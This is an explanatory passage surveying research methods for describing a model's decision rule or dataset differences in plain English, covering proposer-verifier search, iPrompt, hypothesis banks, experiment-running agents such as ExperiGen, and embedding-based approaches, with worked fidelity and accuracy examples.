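# Putting what a model has learned into words: natural-language rules and hypotheses

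## What it means to put a learned pattern into words

A machine-learning model can predict well using a rule that nobody can state, not even the people who trained it. For example, neural networks can tell men from women in photographs of the retina at the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had no rule for doing so by looking. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When researchers picked out features by hand, such as the angles of the blood vessels, and fitted a simple statistical model to them, the model's AUC was 0.78. The network had presumably found something that the hand-picked features missed, but that information was encoded in a very large set of numerical weights that no doctor could read.

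Some research methods search for an English sentence or phrase that states a pattern, such as "mentions food poisoning", and then score it by how well it predicts. Such a sentence or phrase is a description, or a hypothesis when someone proposes it for testing. When the pattern belongs to a model, these methods try to describe the model's decision rule, which is whatever regularity the model uses to turn inputs into outputs, whether or not anyone can state it.

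One reason to want the rule in words is to learn from the model, but people can learn very little from a description that predicts well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that negative restaurant reviews on the website Yelp mention food poisoning, rude and aggressive staff, or dishonest business practices, which a restaurant owner can act on. A competing method predicted the star ratings slightly better, but one of its most predictive hypotheses was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates the rating.

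People also want to check a model before they rely on it. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) ran their method on a popular collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it returned the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". They then gave ten of their own research messages, each containing a link, to a classifier with 99% accuracy on that collection. It marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed.

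Finally, words might let people use what a model has learned without deploying the model. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) calls this idea microscope AI, a term that Olah credits to Nick Cammarata. Developers would train a model only to predict, inspect its insides to find out what it had learned, and use the findings to guide their own actions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users the linguistic knowledge behind its translations. Hubinger also reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents that act for themselves. In a later comment on the post, Daniel Filan said he knew of nothing new about Go that people had learned from the insides of Go programs, although players had learned a good deal from watching the programs'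 moves. In chess, however, researchers have since extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

### Models, datasets and text modules

A description can be about a model's decision rule, the difference between two datasets, or what a text module responds to. Evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for another.

A description of a model's decision rule is wrong if the model works some other way, however well the description fits the world. A description of how two datasets differ needs no model. For example, several research groups had used one collection of sentences to test whether models can tell subjective from objective text. Zhong and colleagues' method described the collection's two halves as "is a quote from a film review" and "is a plot summary of a film", and the original paper on the dataset confirmed that the sentences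 came from those sources. The hyperlink finding also began as a statement about a dataset, and became a statement about a classifier only with the ten messages.

A text module is any function that takes a text and returns one number. The term comes from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. Their examples include a single unit inside a language model and a statistical model fitted to predict how strongly a small region of a person's brain responds to language. For a unit inside a network, the number is its activation, the value it produces for a given input. A unit in a language model usually produces a value at every position in the text, so researchers have to average or otherwise combine these values. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method for describing modules assumes a concise description exists,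 which excludes modules that respond to an incoherent mixture of inputs, and that it covers only the texts that draw the strongest responses.

Many units do respond to mixtures, so some methods start from other numbers, such as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings that Movva and colleagues used have 1,536 entries. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild embeddings or activations from a few active features at a time, which makes many of the features easier to name. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders measure concepts but do not by themselves produce English descriptions of them, so naming the features is a separate step. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering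 concepts that nobody had thought to look for, and less for acting on known ones.

All of this can be treated as one problem. To describe a neuron, Zhong and colleagues propose collecting texts that trigger it and texts that do not, then searching for a sentence that is more often true of the texts that trigger it. This is convenient because the same search procedure serves every purpose. But finding such a sentence only shows a difference between the collected texts, and the sentence is still a guess about the neuron.

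### The verifier

A sentence can serve as a function on texts only if a verifier, which may be a person or a language model, decides which texts it is true of. The language model that writes the candidate descriptions is called the proposer. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the resulting function the denotation of the sentence. For a description φ and a text x, ⟦φ⟧(x) equals 1 if φ is true of x and 0 otherwise. For example, if φ is "discusses the U.S. Election" and x is "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?", the value is 1, even though the question doesn't contain the word "election".

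Researchers have to choose whose judgment counts as correct. In their 2022 work on text distributions, Zhong and colleagues chose human judgment. Their descriptions are comparative, and one text is "more positive" than another if most crowdworkers consider it so. A question-answering model approximated the crowdworkers' judgments, which are expensive to collect, but it detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule-based classifier. The 2024 work computes the denotation by prompting a language model directly, which is cheap but safe only if the model interprets the sentence as human readers do. Otherwise, the score measures a different pattern from the one readers have in mind.

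A symbolic rule, such as an equation, program or logical formula, avoids the difficulty because a machine can carry it out without interpreting English. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) uses rules simple enough to write either in symbols or in English. One of them turns "pouching" into "punuching" and "stoplight" into "stunplight". In Python code, this rule is `word.replace("o", "un")`, and any computer that runs it on "regulation" returns "regulatiunn". The paper's system correctly described the rule in English as "change all o to u n", but the neural network that then had to apply this description turned "regulation" into "regulatinun".

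English makes up for this with its range. A short program that searches reviews for the words "food poisoning" will miss "we both spent the night on the bathroom floor", which an ordinary reader understands at once. Critics reply that English is also vague. Its range also depends on the reader. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) compare their search for sentences to symbolic regression, the automated search for an equation that fits data, with English strings in place of mathematical symbols. They gave language models pairs of numbers and an instruction to return, for example, the sum of the inputs. The large models they tested were accurate if and only if the instruction matched the task. Small models failed even with the correct instruction, so a search that relied on a small model's answers would have had no basis for preferring the correct sentence.

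### Measuring a description

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 restaurant reviews for health inspectors. The candidate description is "mentions food poisoning". A verifier finds the description true of 150 reviews, and the model flags 120 of those.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food poisoning | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Does not mention it | 80 | 770 | 850 |
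| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

**Fidelity** is how closely the description's predictions agree with the model's outputs. Precision is the share of reviews matching the description that the model also flags, 120 out of 150, or 0.80. Recall is the share of flagged reviews that match the description, 120 out of 200, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), which is about 0.69. Plain agreement is 0.89 because it also counts the 770 reviews that neither the model nor the description picks out. It is the highest of these scores but the least reliable, since a rule that never flags anything already agrees with the model on 0.80 of the reviews. AUC shows that such a rule is uninformative by giving it 0.5, compared with 0.78 for the description.

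All of these figures depend on the verifier. A more lenient verifier might count every complaint of a sore stomach as food poisoning and find the description true of 190 reviews, of which the model flags 150. Precision would then be 0.79 and recall 0.75, even with the same description and the same model, because changing the verifier changes the function being tested.

**Predictive accuracy** is how well the description predicts the true label, rather than the model's output, on examples that were not used to find the description. Suppose inspectors find a hygiene problem behind 160 of the 1,000 reviews, including 90 of the 150 that mention food poisoning. The description's precision is then 0.60 against the inspectors' findings, compared with 0.80 against the model. A description can accurately describe a mediocre model, and it can also predict the true label well without matching the model's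 output.

The two measures are connected, and Movva and colleagues prove how. They define the separation S of a yes-or-no signal as the difference in the average true label between the texts where the signal is on and the texts where it is off. They express the infidelity of a description as

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the two shares of texts where each signal is off)

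and show that the separation of the description is at least the separation of the original signal minus δ. In the example, δ is (1 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 0.50. If 130 of the 200 flagged reviews and 30 of the other 800 lead inspectors to a problem, the model's separation is about 0.61, and the theorem guarantees the description a separation of only 0.11. The actual figure is 0.52. So the guarantee says little at this level of fidelity and becomes useful only when precision and recall are both high.

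Examples set aside for such tests are called held-out data. They are needed because a search through enough sentences will eventually find one that fits the sample by chance. For their Yelp study, Movva and colleagues trained on 200,000 reviews, tuned the method on another 10,000 and tested the hypotheses on a further 10,000. Data from a different place provides a harder test, which can also be applied to fidelity. *Glyph* (2026) extracts and names concepts from a model of clinical data, and accepts a name if it separates examples with at least 75% accuracy. Among concepts from radiology reports that were significantly associated with future disease, 88.6% had names that passed at the original site. Of the names tested elsewhere, 76.6% passed at one outside site and 86.7% at another. Radiology reports are a favorable case because they state clinical findings outright.

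**Faithfulness** means that the description names what actually produces the output, not something that merely goes with it. If the model responded to angry language instead, and people who have had food poisoning tended to write angry reviews, every number in the table would be the same. Counting more reviews of the same kind would not tell the two explanations apart. Someone has to change something and watch the result, for instance by deleting the mention of food poisoning from a review, keeping the anger, and seeing whether the model still flags it. The test with the ten research messages worked this way. Researchers can also make an intervention, which means changing something inside the model and checking whether its output changes as the description predicts.

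**Completeness** is the share of the model's behavior or predictive power that its descriptions account for. The description "mentions food poisoning" covers 120 of the 200 flags, or 60%. A stricter measure uses a rule that never flags anything as the baseline. The description raises agreement from that rule's 0.80 to 0.89, which closes 45% of the gap to perfect agreement. Adding more descriptions, such as one about rude staff, may close more of the gap, but some of it may be unavoidable. Zhong and colleagues mention Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words.

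### Sentences as the parameters of a model

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, until the predictions fit the examples. Andreas and colleagues replaced the parameters specific to each task with a string of English words, and they knew of no earlier work that framed a general learning problem as a search over such strings. Their system starts with many practice tasks that come with descriptions. From these it learns an interpretation model f(x; η, w), which takes an input x and a description w and returns a prediction; η stands for ordinary numerical weights. When a new task arrives with only a few examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, η stays fixed and the system looks for the description with the smallest total error L:

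w* = arg min over w of Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ)

There are too many possible strings to try them all, so a proposal model generates a limited number of candidates from the examples (ten in the image experiments and 100 in the string experiments). The system keeps the candidate that gives f the smallest error. In later terminology, the proposal model is a proposer and f serves as a verifier.

In one experiment, the system was given four pictures that shared a property, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and had to decide whether a fifth picture shared it. It was right 70% of the time on test problems, against 64% for the best competing methods and 50% for guessing. It reached 78% when it was also given the true description of the property. On string editing, it got 76% of the test words exactly right, against 62% for the best competing method.

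The strings also allowed a direct comparison between English and symbols, because a formal rule had generated every task. On validation problems, the system did slightly better when it learned from English descriptions (80%) than from regular expressions (76%), a compact notation for patterns in text. But replacing the learned interpreter with a program that executes regular expressions correctly raised the score for regular expressions to 90%. Andreas and colleagues concluded that where a complete and accurate program of this kind exists, there is no reason not to use it.

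In the image experiment, the system's predictions were often right even though its descriptions rarely matched the true ones. In one case, the true description was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". The system generated "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still answered correctly. A partly correct description was sometimes enough to rule out the wrong answer, so correct predictions were weak evidence that the system had found the right description.

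Other researchers questioned whether the sentence helped prediction at all. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) used descriptions during training but let the model decide without writing one. This simpler design outperformed the system of Andreas and colleagues on two image tasks, and the experiments indicated that making a model base its decisions on a sentence can hurt performance, especially when there is little language data to learn from. This is a good argument for the simpler design if prediction is the only aim, but the design doesn't produce a sentence that people can read. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) returned to putting the learned pattern into words, using large language models and requiring the learned parameters to be text that people can understand. The text typically describes the pattern in the training data, and users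 can easily add what they already know about the problem.

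## The case for searching directly for a sentence that predicts

One way to find a description is to treat the task as ordinary statistical learning with English sentences as the candidate models, as Andreas and colleagues did. The objective measures how well a sentence predicts which dataset a text came from or what label it has. Researchers can then choose a sentence using one sample, test it on another, and search harder if the results are poor.

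A direct search also scores the same sentence that people will read. Zhong and colleagues, who set out this view in 2022, considered the alternative of learning a numerical prompt first and then translating it into words. They thought this might be hard, because many different numerical prompts do the same job and the one training finds depends heavily on where training starts. In *From Reasoning to Learning*, He and Chen (2025) consider English better suited than logic or code to forming hypotheses.

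Searching over sentences is harder than adjusting numbers. A training algorithm can nudge a weight and test whether the score improves, but it cannot do the same with a string of words. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a proposer to suggest candidate sentences and a verifier to check them.

### Proposing candidates and re-ranking them

The method starts from two collections of texts, D₁ and D₀, and looks for a sentence s that is more often true of D₁. The objective is classification accuracy, CA. Draw one text at random from each collection, x₁ and x₀, and ask whether x₁ is "more s" than x₀:

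CA(s) = the probability that x₁ is more s than x₀

A sentence with a high CA lets a reader guess which text came from which collection.

The proposer was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its prompt had room for only about 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), so the researchers included five texts from each collection. They then had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tended to add a second claim about group 0, which the verifier could not check on individual texts, so the researchers stopped it from writing the word "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or period.

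Five texts are a small sample. Suppose that "mentions a refund" is true of 60% of D₁ and 20% of D₀. If the texts are chosen at random, then in about one prompt in seven, at least as many D₀ texts as D₁ texts will mention a refund, and the proposer will have no reason to suggest the right sentence. Zhong and colleagues used many prompts to reduce this risk. They also trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and filled two-thirds of the prompts with texts it classified with high confidence. Thirty prompts with two completions each gave them 60 candidates.

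The verifier then checked the candidates on more data. It was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, which received a pair of texts and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A model that answered yes to everything would make every candidate look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers asked each question twice, with the texts swapped the second time, and combined the answers:

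score = ½ × (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

V is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is 1 if the verifier picks x₁ in both orders, 0 if it picks x₀ in both, and ½ if it gives the same answer twice, which counts as a tie. Each candidate's CA was its average score over 400 random pairs, and the system returned the five best candidates.

With an error-free verifier, the refund example works out as follows.

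| x₁ mentions a refund | x₀ mentions a refund | Probability | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | ½ | 0.06 |
| No | No | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 | ½ | 0.16 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

For a predicate that is either true or false of each text, the result is always ½ plus half the difference between the two rates. The objective therefore favors broad patterns. A sentence that is true of 5% of D₁ and of nothing in D₀ scores only 0.525, where guessing scores 0.5. The estimate is also noisy. With 400 pairs, the measured CA of the refund sentence would usually fall within about 0.03 of 0.70, so small differences among the top candidates are weak evidence that one is better than another.

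Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 classification tasks with existing human descriptions of the positive class. They rated the top five descriptions for each task by hand, without knowing which system had produced them. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no verifier or extra training came close to a human description on 7% of the tasks. Re-ranking with the verifier raised this to 31%. Training the proposer on 302 practice descriptions with matching example texts raised it to 61%, and a 175-billion-parameter proposer with the same training reached 76%. The larger proposer's top description alone was close to the human one on 59% of the tasks. A control system that could only repeat the practice descriptions scored 19%, so the trained proposers had learned to do more than repeat them.

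These ratings measured agreement with human annotators, who were sometimes wrong. The best system received the lowest rating, "unrelated", on six tasks. Two of these tasks were the halves of the subjectivity dataset, which the system correctly identified as film reviews and plot summaries. The annotators had instead written "contains subjective opinions" and "is a more objective description of what happened", so the benchmark counted one of the system's most useful findings as two failures. This supports using a predictive objective, which does not depend on anyone knowing the answer beforehand.

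The system also found a flaw in MNLI, a popular dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Given only the second sentences, the system described those from contradicting pairs with the phrase "contains a negative statement". A model can therefore get many examples right by looking for words like "not" and ignoring the first sentence. Other researchers had already found this shortcut by hand, which makes it a good test of the method.

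In another comparison, one of the researchers read 20 texts from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences and wrote a description of each cluster. When crowdworkers judged the descriptions, the researcher's had an average CA of 0.77 and the system's had 0.80. However, the system's score depended partly on the same researcher, who had picked the best of its five suggestions for each cluster.

### Adding a research goal

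A sentence that only restates the label can still get the best score. For example, "achieves higher scores" would do so for someone comparing the style of high-scoring and low-scoring student essays. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt and called the task D5. They scored a sentence by its validity, which is the share of texts it is true of in one collection minus the share in the other. Validity is 0.40 in the refund example, and it ranks simple true-or-false predicates in the same order as CA.

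To test whether the goal helped, they generated 300 problems in which two collections differed in two ways. For example, one collection might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal was to compare topics, the correct answer was "is sports-related" rather than "is in English", even though language separated the collections at least as well. Each system gave one answer, and another language model judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

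| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The goal and the verifier worked best together because they excluded different kinds of bad candidates. The verifier did not take the goal into account and would have ranked "is in English" first, so the goal had to keep that sentence off the list of candidates. The proposer often proposed differences that did not exist, and the verifier removed them. Even so, the best system of 2023 was right on barely a quarter of the problems.

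The researchers also collected 675 real problems, such as comparing complaints about two airlines. On a sample of 100, they rated 79% of the candidates relevant when the proposer was given the goal and 52% when it was not.

The full system produced 3,296 discoveries on these problems. The researchers had withheld half of each collection from the system for testing, but crowdworkers' judgments cost so much that they could check only 21 discoveries, for about $1,500. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the significance threshold so that, on average, at most 10% of accepted discoveries are false. Thirteen passed, including the discovery that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention "lack of legroom" more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The researchers chose the 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so one can infer little from the result about the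 other 3,275.

For the legroom discovery, the verifier estimated a validity of 0.38, but the crowdworkers' answers gave 0.16. The verifier's estimate was higher for all five discoveries that the paper discusses in detail. The two sets of scores tended to rank the discoveries in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.71. The verifier was therefore better at choosing between sentences than at measuring how large a difference was.

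The system also could not determine why a difference existed. It found that women mention children or family more often than men when they describe happy moments. This difference could mean that family matters more to women's happiness, but it would also appear if women mentioned other people of every kind more often.

### Scoring a sentence by following it as an instruction

The iPrompt system, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without a separate verifier. It treats each candidate as an instruction and measures how well a language model performs the task when it has that instruction in its prompt. For examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, it looks for

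s* = arg max over fluent sentences s of Σᵢ f(s, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where f is the log-probability that the model assigns to the example when s accompanies it. A good instruction makes the correct outputs more probable.

The search is a loop. Suppose the data are pairs of numbers with their sums. Given some examples, the model proposes "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". The system scores all four and keeps the best, for example "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". It then cuts each one at a random point, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and has the model write new endings, such as "Combine both arguments" and "Sum the numbers". The system scores these new candidates in the same way and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. The candidates stay readable because a language model writes every ending. An older method, AutoPrompt, swapped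 individual words to improve the score and produced strings such as "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish".

Singh and colleagues ran iPrompt with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on tasks with known answers. Its top sentence was correct on 60% of the arithmetic tasks and on 37% and 28% of the tasks in two collections of language exercises, such as naming a country's capital. AutoPrompt reached at most 13% on any of the three, and proposing sentences without the loop never exceeded 3%. The standard was lenient, since a sentence counted as correct if it contained a suitable keyword. For example, "Create a function named 'sum" counted as correct for addition.

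The gains came mainly from the loop and the scoring. The researchers measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct sentence always heads the list, ½ if it always comes second, and so on. On arithmetic tasks, recovery fell from 0.56 to 0.08 when they allowed only one round. It fell to 0.07 when they put solved examples in the prompt during scoring, probably because the model could then work out the task from the examples even when the instruction was wrong. Hiding the data from the proposer reduced recovery only to 0.40. The model could guess common operations such as adding and squaring without seeing any numbers, and the scoring step picked out the right one. On language tasks, hiding the data reduced recovery from 0.28 to 0.02, because there are far more possibilities to guess from.

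This way of scoring is limited by how well the model can do the task when given the correct instruction. Given the correct instructions, GPT-J got 54% of the arithmetic answers right but only 9% of the answers in the first language collection. Singh and colleagues found that recovery was good on tasks the model could do and poor on many of those it could not. These limits were measured on 2022 models and should ease as models improve, but they will still matter for patterns that no language model can yet apply.

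A sentence that works only for the model that found it might be exploiting a quirk of that model. To check for this, the researchers gave iPrompt's arithmetic sentences to the much larger GPT-3, which answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% with the correct instructions and 41% with AutoPrompt's strings.

They also tested iPrompt on scientific data, using a model trained on scientific text. When iPrompt was given the names of compounds that are toxic to a particular biological target and of others that are not, its top sentence mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs. A control search without real data never mentioned it. But the model's training text may have covered many of these compounds, so the model perhaps needed only to recognize a category it had already learned. Raw protein sequences were harder. A correct keyword appeared among the top 20 sentences in 83% of runs for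 one pair of protein groups, but in 33% for another pair, where the control reached 23%.

### Keeping a bank of hypotheses

No single sentence is likely to explain why some headlines get more clicks than others. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces HypoGeniC, a system that keeps a bank of up to 20 hypotheses and revises it as it works through labeled examples. A hypothesis in the bank states how a feature relates to the outcome, for instance that tweets containing a link are less likely to be retweeted.

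The system first has a language model write hypotheses from a few examples. For each further example, the model predicts the label separately with each of the highest-reward hypotheses, and the system updates their rewards. If enough of these hypotheses predict the label wrongly, the example goes into a pool of failures. Once the pool is full, the model reads only the failures and writes new hypotheses to explain them. The system then keeps whichever old and new hypotheses have the highest rewards.

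The reward for hypothesis i is

rᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ + α × √(log t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the system has tested the hypothesis, cᵢ is how many of those it got right, t is the number of training examples so far, and α sets the size of the second term. The first term is the accuracy so far. The second is a bonus for hypotheses with few tests, which might be better than they look. The formula comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of a gambler who has to learn which slot machine pays best while playing. Suppose that t is 100 and α is 0.5. A hypothesis that was right on 70 of 100 examples has a reward of 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81. A newer one that was right on 6 of 10 has 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so it ranks higher despite its lower accuracy. If it stays at 60%, its bonus shrinks with every test and it soon falls behind.

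Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on invented data about shoe sales. The data listed each customer's age, height, gender, bag size, and hat, shirt and bag colors, and customers always bought shoes that matched their shirt. HypoGeniC recovered this rule and predicted every test case correctly. On real data it found, for example, that hotel reviews mentioning a birthday or wedding are more likely to be genuine. On most tasks, its hypotheses gave more accurate predictions than a prompt with three solved examples.

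To use the bank on a new text, the system can rely on the most accurate hypothesis, take a weighted vote among the relevant ones, or have a language model choose the one that fits best. The researchers also calculated how accurate the system would be if it always chose the best hypothesis for each text in hindsight, and got between 84% and 89% on the three real tasks. They took this as a sign of good hypotheses, but it is weak evidence because these tasks have only two possible answers. A bank of just three hypotheses with random answers would include a right answer 87.5% of the time.

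It is also unclear how much such a bank reflects the proposer's prior beliefs rather than the examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) investigated this question, with HypoGeniC as one of its test methods.

### Agents that run experiments

Newer systems give the language model tools to investigate a hypothesis before accepting it, because a sentence can predict well on new data and still be misleading. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts that the speaker is a Republican, and the relationship is statistically significant. But the phrase is a procedural request that the majority party makes about three times as often as the minority, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Held-out speeches from the same collection would have the same imbalance, so testing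 on them would not reveal the problem.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ExperiGen, that discovered this on its own. It first found the link with Republicans. It then compared majority and minority speakers and fitted a model with both party and majority status, in which the effect of party almost disappeared. Finally, it examined a Congress with a Democratic majority, found that Democrats used the phrase more, and rejected the hypothesis. A competing method that tested each hypothesis only once had kept it as one of its best predictors.

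ExperiGen consists of two language-model agents. The Generator reads a summary of the data, five random examples and the hypotheses accepted so far, then proposes a plausible new hypothesis. The Experimenter chooses how to measure its concepts, which other variables to control for and which statistical test to use. It writes code to compute features such as length or timing, and has a language model label features that code cannot easily detect, such as sarcasm. It then reports the size of the effect and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if no relationship existed. The Generator uses the report to revise the hypothesis, and the agents repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.

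ExperiGen accounts for lucky passes over several rounds with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four rounds, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0125. This correction covers the rounds for one starting idea, but not the number of starting ideas. If the system tried 30 false ideas, it would still accept one or two on average. Sengupta and colleagues partly address this by running a separate test on held-out data before counting a hypothesis as significant.

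Code also lets the search find patterns that no single text contains. In data from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, ExperiGen found that the first reply to a post succeeds 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. A verifier that reads one reply at a time could not have tested this, because the test depends on when the other replies arrived.

The researchers measured predictive accuracy on five standard tasks, both on texts like those used in the search and on texts from a different source, period or subject area. GPT-4o made the predictions using the hypotheses and, for comparison, using three solved examples instead.

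| Task | ExperiGen, similar texts | ExperiGen, different texts | Three examples, similar texts | Three examples, different texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 78.0% | 85.2% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| More popular headline | 70.0% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Signs of stress in posts | 74.0% | 80.8% | 73.4% | 81.6% |
| Stories written by AI | 88.8% | 85.0% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| More persuasive argument | 94.0% | 91.2% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

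ExperiGen's hypotheses also predicted better than HypoGeniC's on all ten test sets, by 1 to 14 percentage points. But on hotel reviews and stress, both methods did better on the different texts, so those texts were probably easier. For stress, the hypotheses also gave almost no improvement over GPT-4o with three examples.

Replacing the statistical tests with a rule that accepted any hypothesis with more than 60% accuracy reduced the number of statistically significant hypotheses much more than it reduced the system's accuracy. On the different hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, while the number of significant hypotheses fell from 16 to 5. On headlines, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5. A bank of hypotheses can therefore predict nearly as well with far fewer sound ones in it, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether individual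 hypotheses are right.

Human reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses that ExperiGen accepted, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues call the rejected share the false discovery rate, but it depends on the reviewers' judgment, since nobody knows the true rules behind headlines or hotel reviews. In a separate study of the Reddit hypotheses, five professors judged 88% of the ones they reviewed to be novel and would have recommended 76% as research projects.

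ExperiGen had found that sign-up forms on a company's website did better when they were horizontally centered and had a soft shadow, and the company also tested this hypothesis in an experiment. It showed the new design to a random half of its visitors and got about 15,100 sign-ups from them, compared with 3,400 from the other half. Random assignment rules out explanations such as a difference between the two groups of visitors, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than any accuracy score. But the experiment tested only one hypothesis, and because the design combined two changes, the result does not show how much each contributed.

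The weak point of this approach is the agent that runs the tests, because its p-values are only as reliable as its choice of test. Sengupta and colleagues gave the Experimenter 20 hypotheses from published studies. With Qwen3-32B, ExperiGen's usual model, it correctly validated 70% of the simple hypotheses and 50% of those that needed several steps of analysis. With OpenAI's stronger o3, the figures were 90% and 70%. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, found that current agents do not reason reliably about statistical tests, and that training them on problems with verified answers helps substantially.

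Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to models as well as datasets. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an agent states hypotheses in English about another model's behavior, writes queries for that model and runs statistical tests on the answers. None of the alternatives the paper describes controlled for false findings; they reported hypotheses based on raw rates or the agent's own opinion.

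Planted rules give a stricter test of agents than human reviewers can. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) built 15 artificial datasets containing 351 such rules. The datasets are tables of numbers and categories, not text, with up to 10 million rows each. A typical rule might be that customers who have not bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. The agents received only the data and the name of the outcome. To check a proposed rule, the researchers changed the relevant variable in the hidden simulation that had produced the data and measured the effect on the outcome.

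The best system, HypAgent, removes from the data whatever its accepted hypotheses already explain, so that the search does not keep returning to the same strong effects. Without this step, the number of duplicate hypotheses rose by 69%. With it, 47% of HypAgent's proposals were correct and it recovered 51% of the planted rules, for an F1 score of 0.49. The next best system, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, scored 0.35. To count as correct, a proposal had to state the size of the effect to within 10%, a stricter standard than most descriptions in English have to meet. Of the 172 rules HypAgent missed, it overlooked the relevant variable in 53 cases, and in the other 119 it found the variable but misstated the form or size of its effect, for example by putting a threshold in the wrong place.

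## The case for finding the pattern numerically and naming it afterwards

A proposer that reads only a few texts at a time can easily miss a rare pattern. If 1% of restaurant reviews mention food poisoning, a prompt with ten randomly chosen reviews will include none of them about 90% of the time, while a numerical model trained on 200,000 reviews will have about 2,000 such reviews to learn from. Supporters of the numerical approach therefore use a numerical model to find the pattern in all the data, and only then use a language model to put it into words.

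A language model can miss patterns even when its prompt includes all the texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They had a language model read all 1,000 together and list unexpected correlations. Whether it found the hidden combinations depended on the order of the texts, while a method that counted numerical features recovered them. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

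Naming is the difficult part of this approach, because a list of numbers may have no short equivalent in English. The main methods try to keep the numbers nameable in different ways.

### Alternating between numbers and sentences

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong and colleagues introduced NLParam, which fits an ordinary statistical model whose features are yes-or-no answers about English descriptions. To sort texts into classes with K descriptions, for example, it gives each class c a score:

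score of class c for text x = w₁⟦φ₁⟧(x) + w₂⟦φ₂⟧(x) + … + w_K⟦φ_K⟧(x)

Each class has its own weights w, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Finding good weights is easy once the descriptions are fixed. To find the descriptions, NLParam temporarily replaces each one with a direction, a list of numbers as long as a text's embedding. The verifier's 0 or 1 becomes the dot product of the direction and the embedding, which is large when the two are similar. A training algorithm can then adjust each direction gradually, using every text in the dataset.

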